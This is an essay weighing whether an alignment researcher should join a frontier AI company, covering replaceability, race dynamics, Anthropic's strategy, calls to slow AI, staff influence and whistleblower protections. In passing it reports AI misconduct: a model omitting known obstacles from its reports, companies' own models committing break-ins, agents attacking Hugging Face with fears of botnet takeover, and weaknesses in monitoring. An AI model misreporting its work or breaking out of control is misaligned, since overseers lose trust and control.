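A company might still cap its safety team while hiring every good engineer it can find for its products. The researcher's safety work would then be easy to replace, but a product engineer's contribution to speed would not be. A shortage of computing power can have a similar effect. On a team as short of it as OpenAI's superalignment team reportedly was, another researcher might only reduce everyone's share. Todd advises candidates to ask the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them. The researcher should also ask whether the team's computing budget would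 grow if she joined.

If there is an even chance that nobody would replace her, the argument is much weaker. MacAskill's figures, applied here to harm, are 10 units for her and 9 for a substitute. By accepting the job, she adds 1 unit of harm if someone would have replaced her and 10 if nobody would have. The average is 5.5, more than five times what the simple argument implies, and the same correction applies to the good she does.

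### The next candidate, and the job that candidate leaves

Being chosen is evidence that she would do the work better than the next person on the company's list. Companies make mistakes in hiring, but 80,000 Hours thinks the evidence still counts, and that if the work is harmful, being better at it makes the harm worse. Interviewers can watch her write code or plan an experiment, but they can't easily find out whether she would report a bad result the week before a launch. So being chosen over the next person is better evidence of her productivity than of her carefulness.

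Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, criticises the simple comparison between one worker and one replacement, because the replacement leaves or passes up another job, which a third person then fills, and so on. If the researcher takes the alignment job, the person she displaces might instead join a rival company and help it move faster. In the race models, this could matter more than anything she does herself, since it might narrow the leader's advantage.

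The displaced person might also take the job she turned down. Suppose that the company and the evaluator both have the same second choice, a man who would do 9 units of good at the company and 5 at the evaluator. She would do 10 at the company and 8 at the evaluator. If she joins the company, he goes to the evaluator, and together they do 15 units of good. If they swap, they do 17. She therefore does more good by joining the evaluator, even though her own work achieves less there, because he would be a poor substitute for her in that job.

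Nobody can trace such a chain very far, so Todd relies on easier questions, such as whether the organisation does valuable work and whether the person fits the job unusually well. This is sensible advice for someone choosing between charities, but it doesn't settle a case like hers, because part of the dispute is whether the company does valuable work.

### One person in 6,000

Even if nobody would replace her, one person may be too small a part of the field to matter. One adviser in the 80,000 Hours survey noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more person in capabilities work would increase their number by one part in 6,000. The adviser thought the benefits to safety of having that person in the field were likely to be much larger, but added that the argument doesn't apply to big actors such as companies or funders.

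If progress rose in proportion to the number of authors, one more author would bring AI forward by about an hour and a half for each year of work, which is a 6,000th of a year. The field has since grown. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. If the number of authors at the conference grew at about the same rate, it would now be nearly 14,000, and one more author would bring AI forward by less than 40 minutes for each year of work. IntuitionLabs gives about 26,000 registrations for the 2025 conference, but those include people who don't write papers.

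Both figures are probably too low for someone at a frontier AI company, because most NeurIPS authors don't work on the largest models. Another adviser in the survey says talent is extremely concentrated, with top researchers and engineers each responsible for a large amount of total progress. If 100 of the 6,000 authors produced half of the progress, each of them would account for 1/200 of the total and each of the others for 1/11,800, compared with an average of 1/6,000.

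Christiano guessed that his own work at OpenAI caused a speed-up of a few tenths of a percent, which supports the same conclusion. If the figure was 0.3%, his effect was about 18 times that of the average author.

Counting people can also overstate the effect, because progress doesn't rise in proportion to their number. The 6,000th researcher usually has a less promising problem to work on than the 60th did, and may largely duplicate someone else's work. A third adviser, who believes people worry too much about speeding up AI, thinks one more engineer or researcher has a small enough effect that other benefits can easily outweigh it.

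The larger problem is that the first adviser gave a number for the harm but not for the benefit, which was supposed to come from learning new skills, shaping norms and perhaps leading a new area of safety research. Many capabilities researchers never do any of those things, and somebody else might have done them anyway. A fair comparison would discount the benefit in the same way as the harm.

One person would probably still matter more in safety than in capabilities. If 1,000 people worked on safety, she would be a thousandth of the effort, and she would probably find more important problems that nobody had tried. That is a reason to go into safety work, but it does little to justify taking a capabilities job on the grounds that the field is already crowded.

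### When Claude might do the work instead

If the researcher turns the job down, an AI system may do the work instead of another person. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. A month earlier, it had published a study of automated alignment researchers, AI systems meant to do the kind of work she has been offered. Both the report and the study come from Anthropic itself, and it used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude leads.

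If AI systems do a large share of a company's research, one more researcher could matter either less or more. Suppose that 100 people do 74% of the research and AI systems do the other 26%. If each person produces 1 unit, the total is about 135 units. When people and AI systems work on separate projects, one more person adds 1 unit, which is 0.74% of the total, compared with 1% if there were no AI labour. But if every project needs a person to choose the question and check the result, and the company has idle AI labour, one more person also puts some of that labour to work and adds about 1.35 units in all.

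The second case is probably closer to the truth while AI systems still need supervision, though computing power may limit the work before the number of people does. The second case applies to capabilities work as well as safety work, so a skilled engineer may now hasten dangerous AI more than she would have in 2021, even though she is a smaller part of the field. If the systems stop needing supervision, the first case will be closer to the truth, and a single employee will make little difference to the speed of either kind of work.

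Alignment is a special case because the substitute is an AI model, the kind of system she would be studying. A model can run experiments on whether models deceive people, but if it might deceive people itself, someone has to check its results. This is a practical worry, since GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes left known obstacles out of its reports. She would therefore be harder to replace in deciding what counts as evidence that a model is safe than in running the tests.

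Automation also weakens a common reason for taking a capabilities job. Some of the advisers in the survey recommended such jobs to people early in their careers so that they could learn skills and use them for safety later. If AI systems take over a large share of research within a few years, these people may not have long to do safety work, and some of their skills may be worth little by the time they start it.

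### What she could do elsewhere

Turning down the job also frees her to work somewhere else, and that can matter more than who replaces her. If she would do 5 units of net good at the company and 8 at the evaluator, then by taking the company job she does good, but 3 units less than she would have done at the evaluator.

80,000 Hours lists many employers outside the AI companies. In government, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute both employ researchers as well as policy staff. RAND and GovAI study how to govern AI. The nonprofits include METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research and FAR AI, and Berkeley, Cambridge, MIT and other universities have academic groups. The list dates from 2024, when there was already much more choice than a few years earlier.

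Government institutes have less access to models and computing power, and they struggle to recruit because they pay less, as 80,000 Hours notes. But low pay also makes her harder to replace. A company that offers very high salaries has other strong applicants if it loses her, while an institute might leave the post empty for a year. The economic analysis supports this for charities, because their staff tend to want that particular kind of work and so don't leave when one more person arrives. 80,000 Hours estimates that each newcomer to a charity adds between half a job and a whole one. For a very specialised employer such as GiveWell, which evaluates charities, the figure is close to one.

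A shortage of money can reverse this conclusion. If a nonprofit has ten good applicants but can fund only one researcher, someone else will do the job if she declines, and the nonprofit would gain more from a donation than from her application. She can ask the evaluator the same question she asked the company. Its answer may be easier to check, since a small organisation knows whether a post has been open for months.

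Evaluators and government institutes also provide independent assessments, which a company can't get by hiring another employee. When METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, part of the value was that the finding came from outside. An equally good researcher inside OpenAI might have found the same weaknesses, but if that researcher had reported that all was well, the public would have had less reason to believe it. Automation doesn't remove this advantage, because a company's own model is a poor source of independent assessments of that company.

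The choice need not be permanent. One adviser in the 80,000 Hours survey was most excited by alignment researchers who spend time both inside and outside AI companies, because each setting gives them a perspective the other lacks. The order matters, though, because an evaluator may be wary of hiring someone from a company, while a company is unlikely to mind that an applicant has worked for an evaluator.

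### Whether Anthropic has too many of them

Some people who approve of safety researchers working at AI companies still think too many have gone to Anthropic. They fear that people who work together will come to think alike, and that others in the field will be slow to criticise a company that employs their friends or might hire them next. If Anthropic then makes a bad mistake, many of the people best able to notice it will work there.

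Replaceability adds to the complaint. At a company that attracts many applicants who fear catastrophe, the researcher's replacement would probably fear it too, and the two would differ mainly in skill, as in the first row of the table. Anthropic can also fill the job with one of its own capabilities researchers, as it has done recently. At a company with few such applicants, the job might go to someone who cares much less about the danger, or managers might cut the position.

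But researchers often do better work alongside others who understand the problem. Ten people at one company can review each other's experiments and share a large computing budget, while one person at each of ten companies may have no colleagues working on safety and no chips to run experiments. A careless company might also ignore a researcher's findings or move her to product work, in which case she would add little even if nobody else there would have done the safety research.

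This reply is strong for the first few dozen safety researchers at a company and much weaker for the next one, because a large team already has enough people to review its experiments. If the researcher's offer is from Anthropic, she should want a specific reason to think she would do the job differently from the next applicant, such as a rare skill or a project that nobody there will take on. If it is from a company with a small safety team, she has less need for such a reason but needs better evidence that the company's managers will act on what she finds.

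## Whether a more careful company at the frontier makes the race safer

Many people who fear AI work at Anthropic because they think it makes its competitors safer too. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, says this idea led to the company's founding. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that a company that built AI carefully, published its safety methods and argued for sensible rules could leave the world safer than it would be without that company. The researcher does some good just by helping Anthropic compete if he is right, but makes the race worse if he is wrong.

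The argument rests on five claims:

1. Someone will build powerful AI whether or not the careful company does.
2. Some developers are more careful than others, and this company is one of them.
3. It has to stay at or near the frontier to influence the rest.
4. The good it does through that influence outweighs the pressure it puts on its competitors.
5. It will stay careful when caution becomes expensive.

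A careful company with no influence only adds another competitor to the race. One that has influence but gives in under pressure may be worse, because others can use its example to justify giving in too. How much more careful the company is also matters. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers graded Anthropic only a little above OpenAI, and the work on subsidies suggests that backing a slightly more careful competitor doesn't reliably lower the risk.

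### Whether someone else would build it anyway

In a July 2025 interview with Wiblin, Karnofsky considered what would happen if everyone who thinks AI is very dangerous stayed away from AI companies. He expected progress to slow only slightly, because the remaining companies would take the investment and a lot of the talent. He would like AI to move more slowly, but thinks slowing it this way would do more harm than good.

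Carlsmith's view of Anthropic depends on the same claim. He doesn't think the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence justify the danger of building it with today's knowledge. The only defensible reason he sees for trying is that someone else might build it instead.

Remmelt Ellen thinks Anthropic's founders helped make the claim true. He says they acted in effect as "moderate accelerationists", starting at OpenAI, where several of them worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3. Ellen draws on a book by the journalist Karen Hao, who reports that Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on ten thousand of Nvidia's most powerful chips at once, when people considered a model large if it took a few dozen. Some colleagues argued for growing more gradually. Google had invented the transformer, the type of network that GPT models use, but its leaders didn't agree to pool the company's computing power for one giant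 model until ChatGPT alarmed them. Chinese companies also waited until ChatGPT came out. Ellen guesses that OpenAI made a product like ChatGPT arrive at least a few years sooner.

Ellen says his case is one-sided, and nobody can know how long the other companies would have waited. Still, the history makes the claim that "someone else would have done it" doubtful for 2019. The claim is much easier to believe in late 2026, when Google, Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies are all building large models, partly because of what OpenAI showed them. The researcher could therefore think both that the founders were wrong to scale up GPT-3 and that Anthropic does good now. She should be more suspicious if a company uses the same reasoning for a step nobody has taken yet, such as letting AI build its own successors without human involvement.

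### What a company can do from the front

Karnofsky describes three ways in which a competitive company can reduce risk. It can find safety measures and make them so cheap and practical that other companies adopt them. It can attract recruits by being responsible, so that rivals who want the same people have to become more responsible too, perhaps with measures of their own. It can also share publicly what it learns about how powerful models behave, whatever its rivals do. He thinks all three are much easier for a company with the most powerful or most popular models.

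He compares the spread of cheap measures to a campaign, funded by Open Philanthropy, that asked grocers and fast-food companies to pledge to sell only cage-free eggs. Once some agreed, others soon followed, and he thinks the companies have kept about half of their pledges, maybe more. The campaign worked because the change cost the companies little, and he believes AI companies could take many equally affordable precautions.

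The comparison is less encouraging about expensive measures, such as keeping a profitable model off the market for a year. The campaigners also changed the grocers without competing with them, so they aren't an example of a careful competitor. But someone had to work out what a better egg farm looked like, and Karnofsky thinks a huge amount of similar work remains to be done for AI. Having powerful models to experiment on probably helps with that work.

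Amodei says the pressure on rivals works largely through hiring. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. thezvi likes this but worries that applicants might cite a practice just to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about what recruits want. Amodei doesn't name the practices or the companies, so outsiders can't check how often this works.

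The spread of safety policies is easier to trace. After Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, other leading companies adopted similar policies. This fits Karnofsky's account, although the companies may also have been responding to governments or to their own staff. Christiano supported such policies because he expected them to make effective regulation more likely, and said he would have had significant reservations if he had expected the opposite. Oliver Habryka, another writer on AI risk, objected to the name "responsible scaling policy" because it implies that a company clearly can scale responsibly.

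Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, the most demanding part of the policies. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Futurism reports. A company that follows this reasoning will give up its most demanding precautions when its rivals are most reckless, but the argument for having a careful competitor depends on the company keeping them then.

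It is also unclear how close to the front a company has to be. Amodei thinks a company has more influence if it leads, but concedes that leading also speeds up the field and that a company behind the leader still has some influence. In March 2023, Anthropic took a more modest position. It said it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research, and had not offered it to the public until the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The next month, a leaked Anthropic presentation to investors described plans to spend a billion dollars on a model ten times as capable as the strongest then available.

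Ellen cites that presentation and later products, such as an AI agent that could operate a web browser, as signs that Anthropic had joined the race. He admits none of the products was a major advance on what competitors had. A company slightly behind the leader could still publish safety methods and show others how its models misbehave. Its recruiting might suffer more, since many recruits want to work on the best models.

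### The world without Anthropic

When Carlsmith joined Anthropic, he thought the company was probably good for the world overall, though he was less sure than he wanted to be. He felt worse about an AI industry without Anthropic than about today's. He also thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of causing human extinction, or of playing an important role in it. He is judging whether the company improves a very dangerous situation, and doesn't claim that what it is building is safe.

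He warns that the comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. If they had stayed at OpenAI, it might be moving faster today but have more people pressing it to be careful. If they worked for nonprofits and governments, capabilities would probably be advancing more slowly and outsiders would be better able to check the companies. Imagining a world without Anthropic can mislead because it is easy to forget that most of its safety researchers would be doing something useful elsewhere.

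Whether Anthropic should close now is also a different question from whether the world would be better if it had never existed. Karnofsky argues against closing. If Anthropic withdrew, he says, many of its rivals would be delighted to have a better chance of winning and an easier time recruiting.

This is part of his reason for denying that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. He says many people think racing is inherently wrong, like littering, because everyone would be better off if people who think as you do held back. He accepts that reasoning for littering, but he thinks too many AI developers wouldn't slow down even if everyone else did, because they don't believe in the danger or don't care about it. He suspects some would accept a 10% chance of destroying the world for a 10% chance of building the most successful business ever.

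The table ranks the possible outcomes for two kinds of rival, with 4 as the best.

| Outcome | A rival who wishes everyone would slow down | A rival who wants to race regardless |
|---|---|---|
| The rival races and Anthropic slows down | 4 | 4 |
| Both slow down | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 3 |
| The rival slows down and Anthropic races | 1 | 1 |

Both kinds of rival do better by racing, whatever Anthropic does. Karnofsky can therefore accept that the race is a prisoner's dilemma and still show that Anthropic can't stop its rivals by leaving. The rival in the middle column would accept an enforceable agreement to slow down, since it prefers 3 to 2, but the other would refuse, and only a government could make it comply. If Karnofsky is right about his competitors, a voluntary agreement is less likely and the comparison with littering is no longer convincing.

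The table leaves out how carefully a rival races. Wiblin asked whether the other companies might spend a little more time on safety if they had one fewer competitor. Karnofsky thought the main effect would be that fewer people worked on capabilities. Most of the race models suggest a larger effect on caution, but there is too little evidence from real companies to show whether he or the models are right.

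### When every competitor is the careful one

Zarkesh came to doubt Anthropic partly because it put more pressure on OpenAI and Google. That pressure has probably grown with Anthropic's success. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, September 2026) described Anthropic as winning the race. In the Armstrong model, a leader makes the race safer only by getting well ahead of its rivals, but Amodei says that the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

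Ellen sees a pattern in how OpenAI and Anthropic began. OpenAI's founders didn't trust DeepMind once Google owned it, and Anthropic's founders didn't trust OpenAI under Altman. Both groups raised early money and recruited engineers by promising to put safety first. Both came to depend on a much larger company, OpenAI on Microsoft and Anthropic on Amazon, which has invested $8 billion in Anthropic. Sutskever has since left OpenAI to found another company, Safe Superintelligence.

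Each group may have been right that it was more careful than the company it left. But if every group that loses faith in the leader starts a competitor, the pressure on all the companies keeps growing. Tan's saviour premium might look like this in practice. Amodei rejects the comparison, and says his "race to the top" doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. thezvi replies that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to set an example, so it encourages others to race as well as to set an example. He wouldn't think the example justified the racing even if others followed it, because he considers Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate".

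A company can show that it is different by doing things that a less careful company would find too expensive. Carlsmith is wary of any case for Anthropic that relies on the company making such sacrifices, especially ones that would cripple its business. He thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, even if its rivals stay in, and turn to advocacy or to alignment research that it gives away, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. There is more reason for this doubt now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public, since leaving the race would cost those investors a great deal.

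### Amodei's call to slow down

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, argues that companies must slow down the improvement of AI so that safety can keep up. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that in six to 12 months a more capable group of agents, if it were just as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

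He doesn't think slowing down would have made sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to show the problems that researchers needed to study. Now, he believes, an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

The essay proposes that every frontier company give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. It also asks companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. It asks democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators this access, so its chief executive called for a slower race without promising to slow his own company.

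Altman said the same day that OpenAI would give evaluators similar access (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). This is better evidence of imitation than the spread of safety policies, because Altman was openly responding to Amodei. Musk wrote "Dario is right". But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could choose not to release what they developed. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also supported Amodei, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. These statements count somewhat against Karnofsky's claim, made more than a year earlier, that his rivals don't want to slow down.

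Safety commitments don't count for much unless the companies act on them. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

Anthropic has kept much of its promise. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by 15 October, six METR employees had offices at the company and about the same access as its risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data or how the models are designed. Anthropic says it can't veto their findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, however, needs approval to publish.

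Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. thezvi concludes that neither company has fully given evaluators the kind of access employees have. The companies also choose their own evaluators. Even so, METR can now see far more of Anthropic than an outsider usually can.

If rivals keep copying Anthropic's safety practices, the difference in care gets smaller, and the researcher has less reason to prefer Anthropic. She might still prefer it if she thinks its rivals would stop improving without an example to follow.

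### What Anthropic did about its own speed

Amodei went further in the second part of his essay on 30 November, proposing a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The law would also regulate the pace of frontier AI development in general and set a speed limit to stop AI from improving itself without people involved.

Anthropic had already delayed its next pretraining run, and Amodei now put the delay at six weeks or more, from November to January, which he called "very substantial" in such a close race. Freedom Bunker reports that no particular incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if progress on security and alignment is too slow. The company has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse, according to the same report. Investors seem to have taken the news calmly, as Anthropic's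 shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

Anthropic also adopted a small version of the speed limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable, but may use it for safety work. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days absurdly short. He had compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow to 50. After reading the second part, he thought he should have written 85 instead of 50.

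Häggström supposes that dangerous AI is six generations of Claude away once AI starts to improve itself rapidly. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, far short of the extra year that Amodei thinks would make a large difference. Waits of 60 to 90 days would provide roughly that year, totaling 12 to 18 months. Even these totals overstate the delay, because people and older models would keep working during each wait. Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment and a first small step.

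Karpf objects to Amodei's role more than to his numbers. He agrees that commercial competition can produce a race to the bottom, but doesn't think the winning company should decide how fast everyone goes. Brivael Le Pogam, who cofounded an AI video company, suspects that established companies would write the rules to keep others out, and he distrusts the officials who would enforce them. The suspicion is reasonable because a leader has something to gain from a slower race, but it fits less well with Anthropic delaying its next model while its competitors carried on. Amodei also says that no one should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves, which is close to Karpf's view.

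### The same argument about China

Governments use a national version of the careful-competitor argument. Axios reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead on AI. President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown on similar grounds.

Amodei accepts part of this. He opposes a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, so he applies to countries a form of the argument that he rejects for companies. But he thinks the United States can slow down if it also holds China back. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his methods for doing so, including restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, protecting models from theft, and preventing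 unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one.

How much time this would allow depends on the size of the American lead. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. He thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, but that would use up all of it. So by his figures, the most valuable slowdown requires China to slow down too, either by agreement or because it lacks chips.

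thezvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei suggests, and doubts that China would push the frontier much further after catching up. If Chinese developers depend heavily on copying American models, they will also slow down when there is less to copy. In that case the United States could take more time than the lead alone would allow.

Bessent's argument also depends on how bad it would be for China to get there first, compared with losing control of AI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that if the United States hurries, it has a 90% chance of being first and a 20% chance of disaster if it is. If it slows down, the chance of being first falls to 75% and the chance of disaster to 10%. If a Chinese victory is as bad as a disaster, hurrying is better, because the expected loss is 28% of a disaster, compared with 32.5% for slowing down. If a Chinese victory is half as bad, slowing down is better,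 with an expected loss of 20% compared with 23% for hurrying. The two choices are equal when a Chinese victory is 70% as bad as a disaster. Someone who mainly fears that nobody will be able to control AI will probably think a Chinese victory is less bad than that, unless they also expect China to be much less careful.

Nobody has properly tested the claim that China won't slow down. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect an American monopoly. His plan combines talks with China with limits on selling it chips, so that reaction is not surprising. The limits may make an agreement harder to reach, but the United States could also offer to ease them in return for one. The two governments have at least agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

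Even if Bessent is right, his argument gives little reason to favor Anthropic in particular. It is a reason to want some American company to stay ahead of China, and OpenAI or Google could do that. It also gives the researcher little reason to turn down the evaluator, since testing American models for dangerous abilities needn't make the country lose its lead.

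## Influence from inside, and the effect of leaving

If a careful company starts to cut corners, its staff may be the first to know. They can try to persuade their managers, act together, warn people outside, or resign. Each option requires something different, and some lose their force once someone has used them.

### Persuading managers

To persuade a manager, the researcher has to hear about a decision before it is final, and the manager has to trust her judgment. She can try as often as she likes, but managers eventually lose patience with someone who objects to every launch and learn to work around her. Still, the trust she has built is wasted if she never objects.

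Rogero doubts that a newcomer could get far, because she would have to gain influence in a company already committed to racing, avoid being won over herself, push against the company's financial interests, and survive the backlash long enough to matter. He adds that the most reckless company sets the pace.

This is a strong argument against expecting to stop the race from inside, but a weaker one against trying to change particular practices. In an online debate about whether safety staff should speak out, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind described large companies as bureaucracies whose parts don't always agree. Mostly different people train models, choose policy positions, run security and talk to the press. An insider can learn which of them will listen, and might get one team to use a safer training method without changing anyone's mind about the race. The researcher thought an internal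 memo would usually do more good than a public statement, which might embarrass the company and make its leaders see safety researchers as troublemakers.

Successes of this kind rarely become public, so nobody outside can say how common they are. Failures are more visible, though they can be hard to interpret. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal. She denies the discrimination. Almost nobody could prove retaliation in a case like this, and colleagues who can't tell what happened may decide to keep quiet.

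### Acting together

Staff acting together have influence only if they share a demand and the company cannot replace them quickly. Both conditions held at OpenAI in November 2023. The board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, and Microsoft offered jobs to him and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Within five days, Altman had returned and most of the board had left.

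This is the clearest case of employees getting their way at a frontier AI company, but they used their power to overrule the board, whose job was to hold the company to its mission. They also had money at stake, because a planned sale of their shares valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Staff might not force a company to be careful, because most of them may want something else. The DeepMind employee was sure that managers at other companies had noticed both the episode, which many people saw as an attempted coup, and the repeated departures of OpenAI's safety staff.

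In July 2026, more than 1,100 staff at leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support a mechanism to help "deliberately pace" AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*. By early September, Nolan put the number at more than 1,300, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic.

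The DeepMind employee had said it would be shocking if more than 50 employees, out of thousands, publicly asked every company, including their own, to stop. More than 1,000 signed the letter, but it asked for a way to slow down rather than an immediate halt, and the signers didn't threaten to stop work. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, so signing it carried little risk. It is good evidence that many employees want governments to be able to slow AI, but it doesn't show that they would defy their employers to get that.

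Nolan suggests that growing concern partly explains why both companies paused some training that summer, though the break-ins by their own models probably mattered more. Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who resigned in September, later claimed that the companies voice support for slowing down without meaning it, to prevent a mass exodus of staff. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports the remark but gives no evidence for it. If he is right, the staff have bargaining power they have hardly used.

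The effect of a walkout also depends on which staff leave. A critic in the online debate thought that if every alignment researcher resigned at once, policymakers would be much more likely to see how dangerous the race is. The DeepMind employee doubted it, because many people who train models not to cheat or flatter users aren't especially worried about catastrophe, and a company could easily present their work to policymakers as alignment. A walkout by alignment staff would also stop the safety work first, whereas one by pretraining staff would slow the work that makes models more powerful.

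Staff may not keep this power for long. As Claude takes over more of Anthropic's research, the company will need its researchers less, and their threat to leave will weaken. Employees who save a joint ultimatum for the most dangerous moment may wait too long.

### Warning people outside

An employee who warns outsiders needs something worth telling them, the freedom to say it, and listeners who believe her. In 2024, OpenAI's contracts made that freedom expensive. Sayidali and colleagues describe how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company, although this put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The law had offered him little protection, so the outcome depended on his willingness to lose the money and on journalists' interest.

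In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter demanding a right to warn the public. They objected to broad confidentiality agreements, and they pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the dangers they feared weren't illegal.

Legislators have only partly closed this gap. Late amendments to California's AI safety law narrowed who qualifies for its whistleblower protections (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*), so the researcher would need to check whether her job qualifies. A federal bill introduced in May 2025 would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law on AI, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. Its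 sponsor tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November (The Legal 500, 2026, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*).

New York City's council is considering a bill that would pay whistleblowers part of any fines that result from their reports, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. The payments could offset some of what whistleblowers lose, but the fines would have to be large. If a whistleblower received 10%, it would take a $20 million fine to match the $2 million in equity that Kokotajlo put at risk.

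An employee can warn people without revealing secrets by giving her own opinion of the danger, though companies limit this as well. The DeepMind employee said that large companies usually let staff speak to journalists or appear on podcasts only if they trust them to avoid embarrassing headlines. Someone who ignored this would probably lose permission first, and might lose the job if she carried on without it. The DeepMind employee accepted the limits as a normal drawback of working at a big company, and thought listeners should assume that a company's researchers aren't saying everything they think.

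The critic thought the harm was much greater. He argued that if researchers can describe their hopes for alignment on a podcast but can't add that they wish the world would stop, the public will think the scientists have the problem under control. He advised them to say it briefly and politely, and to argue with the company if it objected, since either the company would change its policy or they would learn something important about their employer.

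### Planning to be the whistleblower

Some people would take a company job partly to sound the alarm at a critical moment. Rogero is sympathetic, but he doubts a newcomer would know enough to do it. He expects companies to keep the most sensitive information for senior researchers and to restrict access further as the stakes rise. Some people already at the companies say privately that they would blow the whistle, and a new recruit is unlikely to learn more than they do.

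An alignment researcher is a partial exception, because she may run the experiment that reveals the danger. But working for the evaluator METR might now put her in a better position to warn people, since METR has staff inside Anthropic and the company says it can't veto their findings on risks. Someone who would join a company mainly to report what she sees could do that openly as part of her job at METR.

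Rogero also thinks a whistleblower gets only one chance. Even if the law stops the company from firing her, the company can move her away from sensitive work. If she knows this, she may keep waiting for stronger evidence until it is too late. This is a serious problem for someone who plans to reveal confidential information, but less of one for someone who wants to state an opinion. Kokotajlo was still giving evidence to New York's council in October 2026, two years after his dispute with OpenAI, but like most people who leave, he could no longer watch what happened inside the company.

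Rogero's objection about evidence is the hardest to answer. He doesn't expect a single moment when the danger becomes obvious, and what alarms an insider may mean little to anyone else. Coxon had this problem in November, when he said a chart in Anthropic's presentation to investors had been a major factor in his resignation. The chart showed how much more efficient pretraining had become since July 2024, and he read it as evidence that progress was speeding up faster than exponentially. But the vertical axis had no numbers, and according to a footnote, the points were approximate and only illustrative.

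Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida* (2026) reports that Omar Khattab, a researcher at MIT, thought the footnote left the chart with no content. A former Anthropic employee replied that the footnote was standard legal wording and that people should take the chart seriously. Coxon, who could have settled the argument, said he wished he could discuss the absolute figures but wouldn't break his confidentiality agreement.

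### A resignation, and a colleague who stayed

Coxon's resignation in September had much more effect than the chart, although it contained no secret evidence either. He had worked on pretraining for about three years, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and found its efforts sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays an interview he gave to the Wall Street Journal. But he had come to believe that no company could build AI with general human abilities responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

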